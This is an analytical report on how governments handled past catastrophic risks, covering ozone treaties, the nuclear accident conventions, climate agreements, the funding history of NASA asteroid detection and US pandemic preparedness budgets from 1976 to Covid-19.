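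This flexibility soon proved necessary. The ozone loss that negotiators in 1987 believed they were preventing had already begun, and the models behind the treaty had underestimated it. Scientists now calculated that only stabilising chlorine in the atmosphere would make the Antarctic hole permanent. At a 1990 meeting in London, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out.

Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members limited trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them (Jehn, 2026). Once the main producers had signed, a country outside the treaty could barely obtain the chemicals and would lose customers for its refrigerators.

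Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution", an Indian diplomat told Benedick. Industrialised countries had used most of the CFCs, but consumption elsewhere was growing. The EPA projected that by 2100 the world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. To bring developing countries in, the treaty gave them ten years in which they could increase their use before they had to cut it. In 1990 the richer countries also agreed to set up a fund to help them switch away from CFCs, with initial resources that Sunstein puts at $400 million.

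Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the substances. But the system has had failures. American farmers won years of delay in phasing out methyl bromide, a poison for sterilising soil, and emissions of some banned chemicals rose again for a time in the mid-2010s. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization fears it will become unable to track the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the recovery could be delayed by up to a decade by space debris and by emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals that factories still use as raw materials.

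### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. Soviet officials gave a full account in August, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

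The IAEA's members adopted two conventions on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country that has an accident to immediately warn any country that dangerous radiation might reach, and to say what happened, where and when. Warnings about accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary. The Convention on Assistance lets a country ask for help after an accident. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but it may refuse.

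Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors, or provides for inspections or penalties. Joining required almost nothing of a government, and every country stood to gain from its neighbours' warnings. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international warning system in May. Supporting one let him show openness without accepting limits on Soviet reactors.

The Option Space, a blog on AI and geopolitics, gives the IAEA much of the credit for how quickly the conventions were agreed. The Soviet Union and the Western countries were already members, and the agency had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. It had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. The blog argues that the conventions would probably have taken years without the IAEA. This is plausible,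 but it must also have helped that the conventions imposed only light duties. The same agency, with the same experts, did not get a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and even that relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. The United States changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments studied the American reports, and in 1982 the IAEA began safety reviews for countries that asked for them.

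No treaty followed the accident. The Option Space attributes this to the absence of harm across borders, which made the accident look like a domestic failure that the United States could correct by itself. But the American institute later became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which power companies set up after Chernobyl.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, but led only to a non-binding action plan. The simplest explanation is that countries already had a duty to warn one another. The obvious next step was stricter rules for reactors, which would have been far more expensive and would have reduced governments' control over their own industries. Switzerland proposed a binding requirement, but in 2015 the members of the 1994 treaty settled for a declaration. Most of the fallout also blew over the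 Pacific, so neighbouring countries had less reason to demand more. With only three accidents to compare, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

### Why climate change was harder

Ozone depletion and climate change are similar in many ways. Scientists discovered both before the public could notice them, the gases responsible stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, rich countries did the most to cause both, and no country can solve either alone. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, and it had far less effect than the Montreal Protocol.

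Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to the benefits and costs that governments expected. One influential study estimated Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion, while the EPA estimated Montreal's at $21 billion. Prominent analyses found that the country would lose more than it gained from Kyoto. A Clinton administration analysis estimated that an average family's energy bill would rise by $70–110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the total cost per household at $2,700, which Sunstein considers greatly inflated. He cites these figures to describe what officials believed and doesn't endorse any of them. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

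The behaviour of other countries supports his explanation. European governments had resisted limits on CFCs but favoured Kyoto, which required less of them than it seemed to. Germany and Britain both had a target of 8 per cent below 1990 emissions. Germany was already 10 per cent below, largely because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain was 5 per cent below. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by 30 per cent.

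The costs also fell on different companies. CFCs were one of DuPont's many products, and it could sell the replacement, whereas oil companies sell little besides oil. Maxwell and Briscoe expected such concentrated costs to make climate policy much harder. Trade restrictions are also harder to use for climate change, because almost all traded goods take fossil fuel to make. In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) argued that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much deeper the measures must go.

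Most importantly, the countries with the most to gain from protecting the ozone layer were not those with the most to gain from slowing climate change. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) explains that rich countries wanted to protect the ozone layer and could afford to pay poorer ones to cooperate. The most likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay rich countries to stop emitting. Sunstein hoped that a global tax or a market in emission permits would make an agreement more attractive. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that either policy would lower the total cost, but doubted that it would change which countries benefit.

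## Asteroid detection since 1980

Asteroid detection is the search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. Governments could not reduce this threat by restricting human activity, as they could with ozone loss, so they built telescopes to find the objects and developed a way to push one off course, which was tested in 2022. NASA pays for most of this work. Its spending rose from less than $4 million in 2009 to almost $300 million in 2024, although historians have no confirmed case of an asteroid killing anyone.

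### The odds by size

Small objects are far more common than large ones, so the danger depends heavily on size. All the figures below are approximate.

| Diameter | Likely effect | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Broken windows and injuries | 50–200 years | Under 1% |
| 50 m | Could destroy a city | 1,000–2,000 years | Under 10% |
| 140 m | Could devastate a region | 20,000 years | 40–45% |
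| 1 km | Worldwide crop failures | 500,000–700,000 years | 95% |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | Nearly all |

Astronomers estimate how often objects of a given size hit the Earth by multiplying the number of objects by each object's average chance of hitting in a year. They calculate this chance from the orbits, and it is roughly 2 in a billion for a typical near-Earth asteroid. About 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 140 metres, so the chance that any of them hits in a given year is about 1 in 20,000. For the roughly 920 larger than one kilometre, it is about 1 in 540,000.

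These totals include asteroids that nobody has seen. Astronomers estimate how many there are by checking what share of the asteroids detected by a survey is already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids detected are already listed, the catalogue of large asteroids is probably about 95 per cent complete, after a correction for orbits that are hard to observe from the Earth.

Measuring size is harder, because an ordinary telescope records only brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. Astronomers often assume that an asteroid reflects 14 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it. If it reflects only 4 per cent, an object they list as one kilometre wide is almost 1.9 kilometres wide. Infrared telescopes reduce this error because they detect the asteroid's own heat. Estimates of how many asteroids exist are least certain for small ones. A recent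 estimate is that 12 million are wider than about 9 metres, a third of an earlier estimate.

In the 1990s, impact specialists often defined a global catastrophe as one that would kill at least a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people today. If an impact by any asteroid over one kilometre wide would do that, the expected loss without a search would be about 3,700 deaths a year. Astronomers have now found all but about 50 of these asteroids, and none of those found has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The search has therefore cut the expected loss to about 200 deaths a year without deflecting any asteroids.

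### From the dinosaurs to Spaceguard

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. It contained far more than the normal amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. About ten years later geologists identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

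Hardly anyone was looking for dangerous asteroids at the time. According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), the first major search had begun only in 1973. Eleanor Helin and the geologist Eugene Shoemaker ran it with a small telescope in California. In 1981 Shoemaker led a NASA workshop on the danger, but NASA never published the report.

In March 1989 Asclepius, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, passed about 700,000 kilometres from the Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after it had passed. An association of aerospace engineers then urged the government to study the problem, and George Brown, a Democratic congressman from California, took up the cause. In 1990 Congress told NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects.

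The astronomer David Morrison led the group on detection. Its 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, took its name from a warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The group proposed six new telescopes that would find most of the objects over one kilometre across within 25 years. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The group on deflection included nuclear weapons designers, and some astronomers suspected them of looking for new work after the Cold War. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro later warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. NASA did not build the proposed telescopes either, although this objection did not apply to them.

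In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the impacts a year in advance, so they had telescopes around the world pointed at Jupiter when some of the fragments left dark marks as large as the Earth. The impacts were a warning that harmed nobody. That same week the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue near-Earth objects more than one kilometre across within ten years. Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, led the group that wrote the plan. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that there were about 2,000 such objects and that astronomers had found only 7 per cent of them.

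NASA still did not commit to a search goal until 1998. In March that year an astronomer announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), analysed the orbit more thoroughly and found that the Earth had never been in danger, according to JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects*. Two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer. In May NASA told Congress that it would find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects over one kilometre across within ten years, and then set up an office under Yeomans to calculate their orbits.

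*NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) traces the programme to the comet impacts on Jupiter. The sequence fits Kingdon's model fairly well, because Morrison's group had written its proposal two years before the comet hit. But the money arrived four years after the impacts and was only about $4 million a year, less than half of what the group had wanted for running costs alone.

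The search succeeded anyway, partly because it could use equipment that NASA had not paid for. By 2000 most discoveries came from LINEAR, a project that used Air Force telescopes designed to track satellites. There were also fewer large objects to find than expected. SpaceRef (2000) reported that astronomers had found 410 by the end of June and were about halfway to the goal. If there had been the 2,000 expected, they would have been less than a quarter of the way. NASA reached its goal of 90 per cent around 2010, about two years late.

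### A law without money

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. It named the law after Brown, who had died in 1999. The new task was much harder because there are about 27 times as many objects over 140 metres as over one kilometre, and a 140-metre asteroid is about 50 times fainter than a one-kilometre one at the same distance.

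Congress provided no money for it. According to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), the search continued for five years on less than $4 million a year, which was less than employees at NASA headquarters spent on travel. The table shows later funding in cash terms.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence ($ million) | Share of NASA's budget | Main use or reason for change |
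|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | No sustained programme | | |
| 1998–2007 | 3–5 a year | 0.03% | Search for objects over 1 km |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 0.02% | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0.11% | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0.23% | Plan to move an asteroid near the Moon |
| 2017 | 60 | 0.31% | Early work on DART |
| 2019 | 157 | 0.73% | Building DART |
| 2023 | 137.8 | 0.5% | Early work on NEO Surveyor |
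| 2024 | 296.7 | 1.2% | Building NEO Surveyor |
| 2026 | 300, for NEO Surveyor alone | | The same |
| 2028 (2025 forecast) | 81 | 0.4% | NEO Surveyor in operation |

Casey Dreier, who works on space policy for The Planetary Society, an advocacy group, found that the first two large increases in funding for asteroid searches came from NASA's plans for human spaceflight. In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration cancelled a programme to return to the Moon and chose an asteroid as a destination instead. In the same budget request, it asked for five times as much money to search for asteroids, which it described as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration". The administration doubled the request for 2014, when NASA was planning to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and needed to find a suitable one.

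The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had also published a report in early 2010 on what larger budgets could achieve. That report could explain the first increase just as well as the astronaut programme does, but it explains the second less well. NASA abandoned the asteroid visit in 2017. Money for the search fell from $43.9 million to $35 million the next year and rose to $59 million the year after, so the programme continued without its original justification.

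### Chelyabinsk and DART

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody had seen the asteroid coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It was the first impact in modern times to injure large numbers of people. Dreier argues that it probably didn't cause the larger 2014 budget, because the White House had already settled its request when the asteroid arrived.

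Chelyabinsk had more influence on institutions. In 2016 NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office under Lindley Johnson, a former Air Force officer who had run the search for years. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, links the office's creation to growing concern about impacts after the explosion. Governments also set up an International Asteroid Warning Network, though a United Nations committee was already discussing the idea when the asteroid exploded.

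The next increase in the budget paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into a small asteroid. Congress began giving the project extra money in 2017, before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was largely because the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was managing DART and had no other planetary mission to follow the one it was finishing. In 2019, NASA planned to spend about $314 million on DART over eight years.

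In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at 14,000 miles an hour. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes; NASA had defined success as at least 73 seconds. This showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path, but no country keeps one ready to launch. Deflection also depends on early detection, because a small push works only if it comes years before the impact.

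### The missed deadline and NEO Surveyor

According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids over one kilometre, with about 50 left to find. They had found 11,373 over 140 metres, with about 14,000 left, which makes that catalogue about 45 per cent complete. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the figure at about 40 per cent (The Washington Times, 2026). On either figure, NASA was less than halfway to its target more than five years after the 2020 deadline.

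The planned remedy is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will find dark asteroids ground telescopes miss and look closer to the Sun than they can. The astronomer Amy Mainzer and her colleagues proposed an earlier version in the 2000s, but it repeatedly lost NASA's competitions for science missions. The judges wanted discoveries about the solar system, which put a telescope meant mainly to protect people at a disadvantage. The project moved ahead only after NASA gave planetary defence its own budget line and announced in 2019 that it would build the telescope outside the competition.

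Funding was still not secure. For 2023 the White House proposed a deep cut that would delay the telescope's launch by about two years, and the National Space Society's *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut* urged the public to ask Congress for $170 million to keep a 2026 launch possible. Congress restored only part of the money. NASA approved construction in December 2022, ten weeks after DART's success, with a launch deadline of June 2028. The test may have helped, but even before it the White House had planned to delay the telescope rather than cancel it.

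The project has kept to that plan since. In July 2026 the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported a total cost of $1.595 billion and a deadline of June 2028, both unchanged. NASA had also reported a lower, preliminary cost estimate, and in 2025 it was aiming to launch in September 2027. In October 2026 NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft. According to modelling for the mission, astronomers will have found about 76 per cent of the objects over 140 metres after its first five years of observing. NASA is therefore unlikely to meet the 2020 target before the late 2030s.

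Since 2025 the programme has also survived a serious attempt to shrink NASA. The White House proposed cutting the agency's science spending from $7.3 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion but raising planetary defence slightly, to $304.2 million, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). Congress rejected most of the science cuts and gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million, $34 million more than requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The next request again proposed cutting science, this time by 46 per cent, according to Dreier's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026). It kept NEO Surveyor, and a congressional committee approved $283.7 million for the telescope in May 2026, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

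Most of the growth in funding since 2014 has gone to two spacecraft. In 2024 everything in the programme except NEO Surveyor, including ground-based telescopes, received $41 million, about the same as ten years earlier and less after inflation. NASA forecasts $44 million for this work in 2028. The forecast includes no third spacecraft, so total spending would fall by about three-quarters from 2027 to 2028.

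### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
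| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | About 2% |
| Later in 2025 | Effectively none | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | Effectively none | None |

The odds rose and then collapsed because new observations narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could be. A few weeks of observations cannot fix an orbit exactly, so astronomers calculate a long, thin band of possible positions on the date of the possible impact. Suppose the band is 1.27 million kilometres long, every point in it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies inside it. The chance of an impact is then 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the band to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Further observations will probably shorten the band until the Earth is outside it, and the chance then falls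 to almost nothing.

A rise from 1 to 3 per cent therefore did not mean that the odds would keep rising. At 3.1 per cent, there was still a 96.9 per cent chance that better data would rule out an impact. The odds had also risen and then fallen for Apophis, a larger asteroid whose chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 briefly reached 2.7 per cent in December 2004.

The official response followed rules that governments had agreed about ten years earlier, so nobody had to decide during the alarm how seriously to take the threat. The warning network must notify the United Nations when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It sent its first formal warning on 29 January 2025, two days after asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed that threshold, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).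 A separate group of space agencies discussed possible missions but had not recommended one when the danger passed. Astronomers got time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid.

A lunar impact remained possible for another year. In February 2026 Webb observed the asteroid twice more, when it was too faint for any other telescope, and NASA (2026) then calculated that it would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. Such alarms will probably become more common. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should discover hundreds of thousands of near-Earth objects, some of which will fade from view before ground telescopes can rule out an impact.

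The alarm had little visible effect on spending. A few months later, the White House requested only $7.5 million more than the 2024 budget. Since 1989, close approaches and impacts have similarly led to studies, targets and offices much more often than to funding.

### Why the programme kept its money

The low cost of planetary defence helped. Even in 2024 it was less than $1 per American, so the United States could pay for most of the world's search without waiting for other countries to contribute, which largely avoided free-riding.

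Astronomers could also show what the money bought. They know roughly how many objects remain undiscovered and can calculate how much risk each discovery removes. These estimates made it possible to set a target of finding 90 per cent, and Congress could check NASA's progress against it. The 2005 target brought no money for five years, but supporters of NEO Surveyor could point to it as a legal duty once NASA had missed the deadline. Governments do not fund threats in order of expected loss, however, since they spend far less on large volcanic eruptions, which are more likely to cause a worldwide disaster.

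No industry loses anything when astronomers find an asteroid, so the programme never faced opponents like the CFC producers. The laboratories and companies that build spacecraft gain from it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 12 per cent said the same about sending astronauts to the Moon. This popularity made the programme safe to support but did not determine its size, since NASA spent about 26 times as much on human exploration as on planetary defence in 2024.

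NASA's own interest in the task probably mattered most for the growth after 2010, because Congress had set ambitious goals for years without funding them. NASA was reluctant at first. It left the 1981 report unpublished, did not build the telescopes that Morrison's group wanted, and treated a telescope for planetary defence as a weak science project. Its budget requests grew when asteroids became useful to the astronaut programme. By the time that programme's asteroid plan ended, planetary defence had an office, a budget line and staff responsible for requesting more funding.

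## Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

New diseases appear often enough to show how one government responds to repeated threats of the same kind. Between 1976 and 2014, American presidents repeatedly asked Congress for emergency money after outbreaks that had killed few Americans or none, and Congress granted most of it. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans, but Congress did not fund the long-term plan that followed. The table gives the sums, unadjusted for inflation.

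| Alarm | Requested | Granted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | $134 million | $135 million | Vaccination stopped after ten weeks |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion | Grants to states and hospitals halved by 2020, after inflation |
| Project BioShield, 2003–04 | Almost $6 billion | $5.6 billion over ten years | Annual budgets replaced the ten-year fund |
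| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion | New money for the health department fell by 98 per cent in a year |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion | Officials moved some of it to Zika in 2016 |
| Covid-19, plan of 2021 | $65.3 billion | No long-term fund | Requests for $88 billion and $20 billion also failed |

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In January 1976 influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, and one of them died. Many of the sick had the strain already circulating, but the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in the recruit who died and a few others. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against swine flu, and scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

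In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reported one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infections at Fort Dix, which meant that the virus had passed from person to person. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no similar outbreak.

The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but none argued for a figure at the meeting. They had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grow influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, were about to slaughter the roosters now that the season's production was over. The committee agreed that companies should make a swine flu vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it to people.

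Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the advice moved up through the government. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memorandum of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. The health secretary, David Mathews, had asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". Yet two days after Sencer's memorandum, Mathews told the budget director of projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

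In 1940 fear of blame delayed spending on the atomic bomb, because Congress might have investigated a failed experiment. In 1976 it encouraged spending on a vaccine, because officials now had a familiar danger, a cheap remedy and a written recommendation to use it. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had turned down a vaccine because the risk was only 2 or 5 per cent. One of President Gerald Ford's advisers remembered thinking that Sencer's memo would leak if Ford refused, and called the memo "a gun to our head".

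On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress soon provided $135 million. His aides had warned him that he could not win politically, and Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that he simply wanted to protect public health.

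Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee who was not invited to the meeting with Ford, had suggested a more cautious approach. He wanted to know what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

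Expected loss supports Ford's decision to buy the vaccine, even though a deadly pandemic was unlikely. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, a 2 per cent chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918, and a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million Americans. The expected toll is 400 deaths. If the campaign could have prevented half of them, it would have cost $675,000 per life saved, or about $4 million in today's money, well below the $7 million at which Shulman and Thornley valued a life in their cautious calculation. The case for injecting everybody before the virus had reappeared was much weaker, because it also depended on the vaccine having almost no side effects.

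The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for injuries. Congress agreed in August, shortly after a deadly outbreak of pneumonia at a veterans' convention in Philadelphia raised fears that swine flu had arrived. Laboratories had already ruled out influenza when Congress acted. The cause was a bacterium, and doctors named the illness Legionnaires' disease.

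Vaccination began on 1 October. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar report that 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors found that some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or some 450 cases in all. That risk would have been acceptable during a deadly pandemic, but swine flu had not reappeared. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

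The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977, and the government eventually paid about $90 million in compensation for injuries. When Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the officials involved more than a year later, many were still badly shaken. Thirty years later Sencer and Millar still believed that governments should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, though they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate. Some later officials learnt Alexander's lesson, and when a new influenza virus spread in 2009, the health department ordered a vaccine first and decided separately whether to use it.

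### Anthrax and Project BioShield

In the autumn of 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. President George W. Bush asked for an extra $1.5 billion for defence against biological attacks, and Congress provided more than he had requested. According to Undark (2020), Bush approved $2.8 billion in January 2002, including $940 million for state and local health departments, and by one estimate the government spent more than $61 billion on biodefence over the following decade.

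The anthrax letters prompted a response that influenza does not, though influenza kills thousands of Americans in an ordinary winter. The letters looked like the start of an enemy campaign, arrived within weeks of September 11, and in some cases reached Congress. This fits the idea of securitisation well. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) explain in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* that some of the groundwork already existed. In 1998 President Bill Clinton had reportedly read a novel about a biological attack and pushed for a national stockpile of medicines.

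A company that developed a treatment for anthrax would have only one likely customer, the government, which might lose interest before the treatment was ready. To address this, Congress approved Project BioShield in 2004 and set aside $5.6 billion for ten years, so that officials could promise in advance to buy a product that worked. Setting the money aside protected it from annual budget disputes better than an ordinary grant would have, although Congress later took some of it for other purposes.

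The promise of payment on delivery was not enough for small companies. In 2004 the government signed an $877 million contract with VaxGen, a biotechnology company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would receive most of the money only when it delivered the vaccine. It fell behind schedule, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. That year Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay companies during the long period between early research and a finished product.

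BioShield also shows how much the type of threat mattered. In 2003 SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread from China to more than 20 countries, although it killed nobody in the United States. Sharfstein and Lurie point out that BioShield still concentrated on terrorist threats such as anthrax and smallpox.

### Bird flu and Ebola

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read an advance copy of *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, recalled that he gave her the book and said, "Look, this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy" (Good Morning America, *George W. Bush in 2005*). In November, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic.

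The book was probably not the only reason. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed about 60 people in Asia since 1997, and scientists feared that it would begin to spread easily between humans. A failure at one factory in 2004 had cut off half the country's supply of injectable influenza vaccine. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and exposed serious weaknesses in the government's response to disasters, and bird flu reached Europe soon afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the administration had requested $120 million for pandemic preparation in February 2005 and another $150 million in July. The November request was 26 times as large as those two together. Because the book, the hurricane and the spread of the virus all came between July and November, one cannot tell from the timing which mattered most.

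Bush wanted Congress to commit money for three years at once. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December, most of it for the first year, and $2.3 billion the following June, but never granted the $1.16 billion planned for 2008. Most of the health department's share was for vaccine factories and stockpiles. In 2007 Congress tried to add $625 million through a bill that was mainly about the Iraq War, but Bush vetoed the bill and Congress dropped the money from the version that passed.

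| Fiscal year | Health department money for pandemic influenza ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 |
| 2005 | 182 |
| 2006 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 |

The fall in funding in 2007 was less severe than it looks, because building a factory is a one-time expense and the department could spend much of the 2006 money over several years. The early investment also helped in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic and companies could make a vaccine using eggs that the government had reserved. Congress added $7.65 billion that year. The pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and the problems it revealed in local health departments led to no major reform.

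In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It killed more than 11,000 people, about 40 per cent of those known to have caught it. Weeks before the US midterm elections, a traveller with Ebola infected two nurses in Texas and died, and many Americans were badly frightened. President Barack Obama requested $6.2 billion, and in December Congress granted $5.4 billion, partly to help other countries detect outbreaks. When Zika spread in the Americas in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to approve emergency money, so the administration moved more than $500 million from the Ebola funds to the Zika response.

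Some of the Ebola money had a measurable effect. In a government survey that Greenberg (2020) cites, about 70 per cent of hospital administrators said their hospitals had been unprepared for such a disease in 2014, and only 14 per cent said so three years later. The administrators also warned that staying prepared would be hard because other needs competed for the same money and staff.

### What the budgets show

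Many health experts believe this history follows a pattern they call "panic and neglect", in which funding surges during an outbreak and governments withdraw it afterwards. In November 2019, weeks before doctors identified the first cases of Covid-19, a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned of the same pattern in *Ending the Cycle of Crisis and Complacency in U.S. Global Health Security*.

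The budget figures support most of this description. The CDC's preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from $939 million in 2003 to $675 million in 2020, and grants to hospitals fell from $515 million to $275 million. Greenberg found that the combined total had roughly halved after adjusting for inflation. KFF Health News reported that one grant in Columbus, Ohio, paid for more than 20 staff in 2006 and about 10 when Covid-19 arrived.

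But spending stayed above its pre-2001 level, when these large programmes hardly existed. The decline was gradual, spanning three presidencies, and Congress sometimes resisted it. President Donald Trump proposed cutting the grants for hospitals and laboratories by 17 per cent in 2018, and Congress kept them roughly level. That year Congress also created a reserve fund for the first weeks of an outbreak, which held $135 million when officials needed it in February 2020.

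Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that CDC preparedness funding fell between 2011 and 2020, while spending on prevention research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 2008 to 2019. Local health departments lost more than 55,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017, largely because the financial crisis had reduced state and city budgets. Emergency money was temporary and came with conditions, so departments could use it more easily to buy equipment than to replace those workers with permanent staff.

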